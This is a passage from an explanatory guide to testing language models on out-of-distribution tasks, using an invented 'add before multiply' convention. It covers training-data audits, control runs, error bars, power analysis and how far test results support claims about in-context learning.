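Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if the distribution of some attribute differs from that in the training data. It is representationally OOD if its items lie outside the region that the training data occupy in a space of learned or hand-designed features. They projected this space onto a plane and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material.

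In one database, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in regions the training data covered well, even though the model had never trained on a compound with magnesium. But 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside those regions, and on those the model did about as badly as if it had always predicted the average. In another test, a model trained on simpler materials was tested on materials with five or more elements. Of these test materials, 92% were within the range of the training data, though other researchers had presented success on such materials as an emergent ability of deep learning.

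More training data helped only inside that range. When Li and colleagues withheld hydrogen compounds from training and increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, the average error on those compounds rose fivefold. Success on a statistically OOD test is therefore weak evidence that more data will help with truly different materials.

Li and colleagues report that the density measure tracks prediction errors only roughly. The measure also depends on the choice of features, which is a serious problem for prompts. An ordinary text embedding would probably place "2 + 3 × 4 → 20" very close to "2 + 3 × 4 → 14" because they differ by one number, even though they come from different rules. A tester who used that embedding could conclude that the notation was well inside the training range after measuring only how similar the text was.

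### Audit exposure

To audit the separate claim about training, the tester should search the training data for any text that teaches the reversed order, using a duplicate search that compares meanings. Such text includes descriptions in words, programs that evaluate expressions with a non-standard order of operations, and the same convention under other symbols. Web pages may also contain 2 + 3 × 4 = 20 as a common mistake. These pages would give the model practice with the answer but through a different rule, since people who make this mistake usually work from left to right.

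If the search finds the whole convention, the test can still support the claim about long expressions, but the tester cannot claim that the rule was new, even if the laboratory invented it independently. If the search finds only ordinary arithmetic and brackets, the tester can claim that the combination was new.

### Run the controls

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation for a high or low score:

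| Control | In the invented test | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Context-free run** | Give the query without the examples | Crediting the examples with an answer the model could give anyway |
| **Comprehension check** | State the convention in words, then give an expression | Mistaking trouble with using the convention for a failure to infer it |
| **Nearest-example baseline** | Have a program copy the answer of the most similar example | Counting retrieval as use of the rule |
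| **Familiar version** | Give the same calculation with brackets | Blaming the convention for mistakes in arithmetic |
| **Trained model** | Fine-tune a copy on thousands of expressions in the notation | Blaming in-context learning when the network could not learn the task at all |
| **Human solvers** | Give people the same examples and queries | Blaming the model for unclear or faulty items |
| **Related benchmark** | Reverse the order of "and" and "or" in logical expressions | Taking skill with one format for a broader ability |

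In the context-free run, the model should score close to zero on the notation, because it will multiply first. As with CL-bench, such a low score would not show that the convention was absent from training. A high score would mean that something in the queries reveals the answers, as the wording of the hypotheses did in the natural language inference datasets.

Passing the comprehension check doesn't guarantee success, since GPT-4 could find the next letter in a fictional alphabet but still failed the analogies. The check is most useful when the model fails it. If a model cannot evaluate 3 + 5 × 2 after reading "add before you multiply", its low score when given examples instead doesn't show whether it can infer the convention.

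A program that copies the nearest example should almost always be wrong here, because changing one number usually changes the answer. In a test with only two possible labels, copying might be right most of the time. Simple methods that do more than copy can serve the same purpose. In the materials study, boosted trees made it much harder to argue that success required an advanced network.

A tester who includes the familiar version should report both scores rather than rank models by the gap between them. Yu and colleagues warn that the gap can shrink because performance on familiar data gets worse. A model that scores 60% on brackets and 55% on the notation has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 70%, but it is worse at both.

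The trained model has to learn the same task the original model faced. Wang and colleagues' control for Llama was weak because its task was much easier. Even a good control of this kind shows only that the network can learn the convention by changing its weights, not that six examples are enough.

Testing people can show whether six examples are enough for at least one kind of learner. Hupkes and colleagues suggest borrowing more from experiments on human generalisation, because psychologists can't control what an adult has already learned either. They note that an ordinary participant has almost certainly never conjugated an invented verb, which is less certain for a language model. In the laboratory's test, people and models both habitually multiply first, so the comparison is reasonably fair on that point. If most people give the left-to-right answer, the examples are probably the problem.

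The related benchmark needs enough room for scores to rise or fall, which TrueDetective may have lacked in the murder mystery experiment. In the logical version, "true or false and false" is true in the usual order, where "and" comes first, and false in the reversed order, where "or" does. A model that can infer the reversed order with both logic and numbers has a more general ability than one that can infer it only with numbers.

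### Calculate the uncertainty

Suppose that at one distance the model answers 200 expressions in each version. It gets 160 right with brackets (80%) and 140 right in the notation (70%). For a score p on n independent items, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores as the square root of the summed variances:

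SE = √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.043

The standard error of the drop is 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 4.3, or from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. The unfamiliar convention probably lowers the model's accuracy, but the effect could be trivial or large. If the true drop were 10 points, a test of this size would detect it, meaning the interval would exclude zero, only about 64% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, the laboratory would need about 1,100 items per version. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before running the test.

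Pairing the questions can narrow the interval. Each expression in the notation has a twin with brackets that contains the same arithmetic, hard or easy. Miller gives a paired formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also works for comparing one model's scores on two versions of each question. If the scores on twins have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points and the interval runs from 4.0 to 16.0.

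Shared prompts widen the interval. Suppose each version uses 20 sets of examples, with ten queries for each set. A set that happens to work well raises the scores on all ten of its queries, so those scores aren't independent. In the unpaired comparison, a correlation of 0.1 between scores within a set would multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The interval would then run from −1.6 to 21.6 and include zero. On a real reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

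In all these calculations, the 200 items are a sample of expressions from a single convention. Even a million such expressions wouldn't show how the model handles unfamiliar conventions in general. To measure that, the laboratory would need to test many conventions and treat each one as a cluster.

The usual standard error formula becomes unreliable when a test has few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%.

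The tester can also create a false success by trying many prompts on the test items and reporting the best result. If 20 wordings all had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 76% on average. Yu and colleagues describe the same problem in image recognition, where researchers used test data to choose a model's settings. Testers can avoid it by choosing the wording on separate items. Testing several models at several distances creates a similar problem, because some differences will look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) recommends both question-level pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons when comparing more than two models.

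*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks. The first, a null test, compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. If these differ by 10 points, a 10-point drop on the notation means little. The second sets in advance the largest difference that will count as no difference. With scores of 80% and 78% on 200 items each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 10 points, so a tester who had set the limit at 5 points could not claim that the model did equally well on both versions.

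### Limit the conclusion to what the controls allow

If the context-free run and the copying program both score close to zero, 70% on the notation is strong evidence that the model uses the examples. The tester can also count how many of the 60 errors match "multiply first" and how many match "left to right". If most match "multiply first", the model's habit probably overrode the examples. If they match none of the candidate rules, arithmetic mistakes are the more likely cause.

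The full set of results usually fits one of these patterns:

| Result | Claim it allows | Claim it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| **High without context** | The model can answer from training or from clues in the query | The model learned the task from the prompt |
| **High only near the examples** | The model can use the examples for similar queries, perhaps by a shortcut | The model found a rule that it can apply more widely |
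| **High at every distance, with a low context-free score** | The model generalises from the examples over the range tested | The rule was new relative to training, unless an audit supports this |
| **Low, with comprehension failing** | The model cannot use the convention as presented | The model cannot infer rules from examples |
| **Low, with comprehension and the familiar version both high** | The model did not reliably infer and apply this rule from these examples | The model cannot learn any new rule in context |

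The third pattern also requires the copying program to fail. Even then, the result covers only the dimension the tester varied. For example, success on expressions with nine operators is no evidence about an expression with a new sign for subtraction.

### What design cannot fix

When the training data are closed, the laboratory can run every control and still not know whether the model was trained on the reversed order of operations. The laboratory can search the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3, but that may not be the model it wants to use, and a result for one model doesn't establish what another was trained on.

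Publishing a test makes it easier for others to check, but less reliable for later models, which may have trained on it. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study in which models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a new, unpublished version of GSM8K than on the original. A trusted third party can keep a test private, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to verify. Replacing the items regularly avoids this problem but makes scores from different years harder to compare. Islam and colleagues can regenerate their questions automatically, which helps against leaked copies but not against training on the same textbook material.

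There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between tasks. The laboratory can order its queries by number of operators, but it has no common scale for comparing two extra operators with a reversed order of operations.
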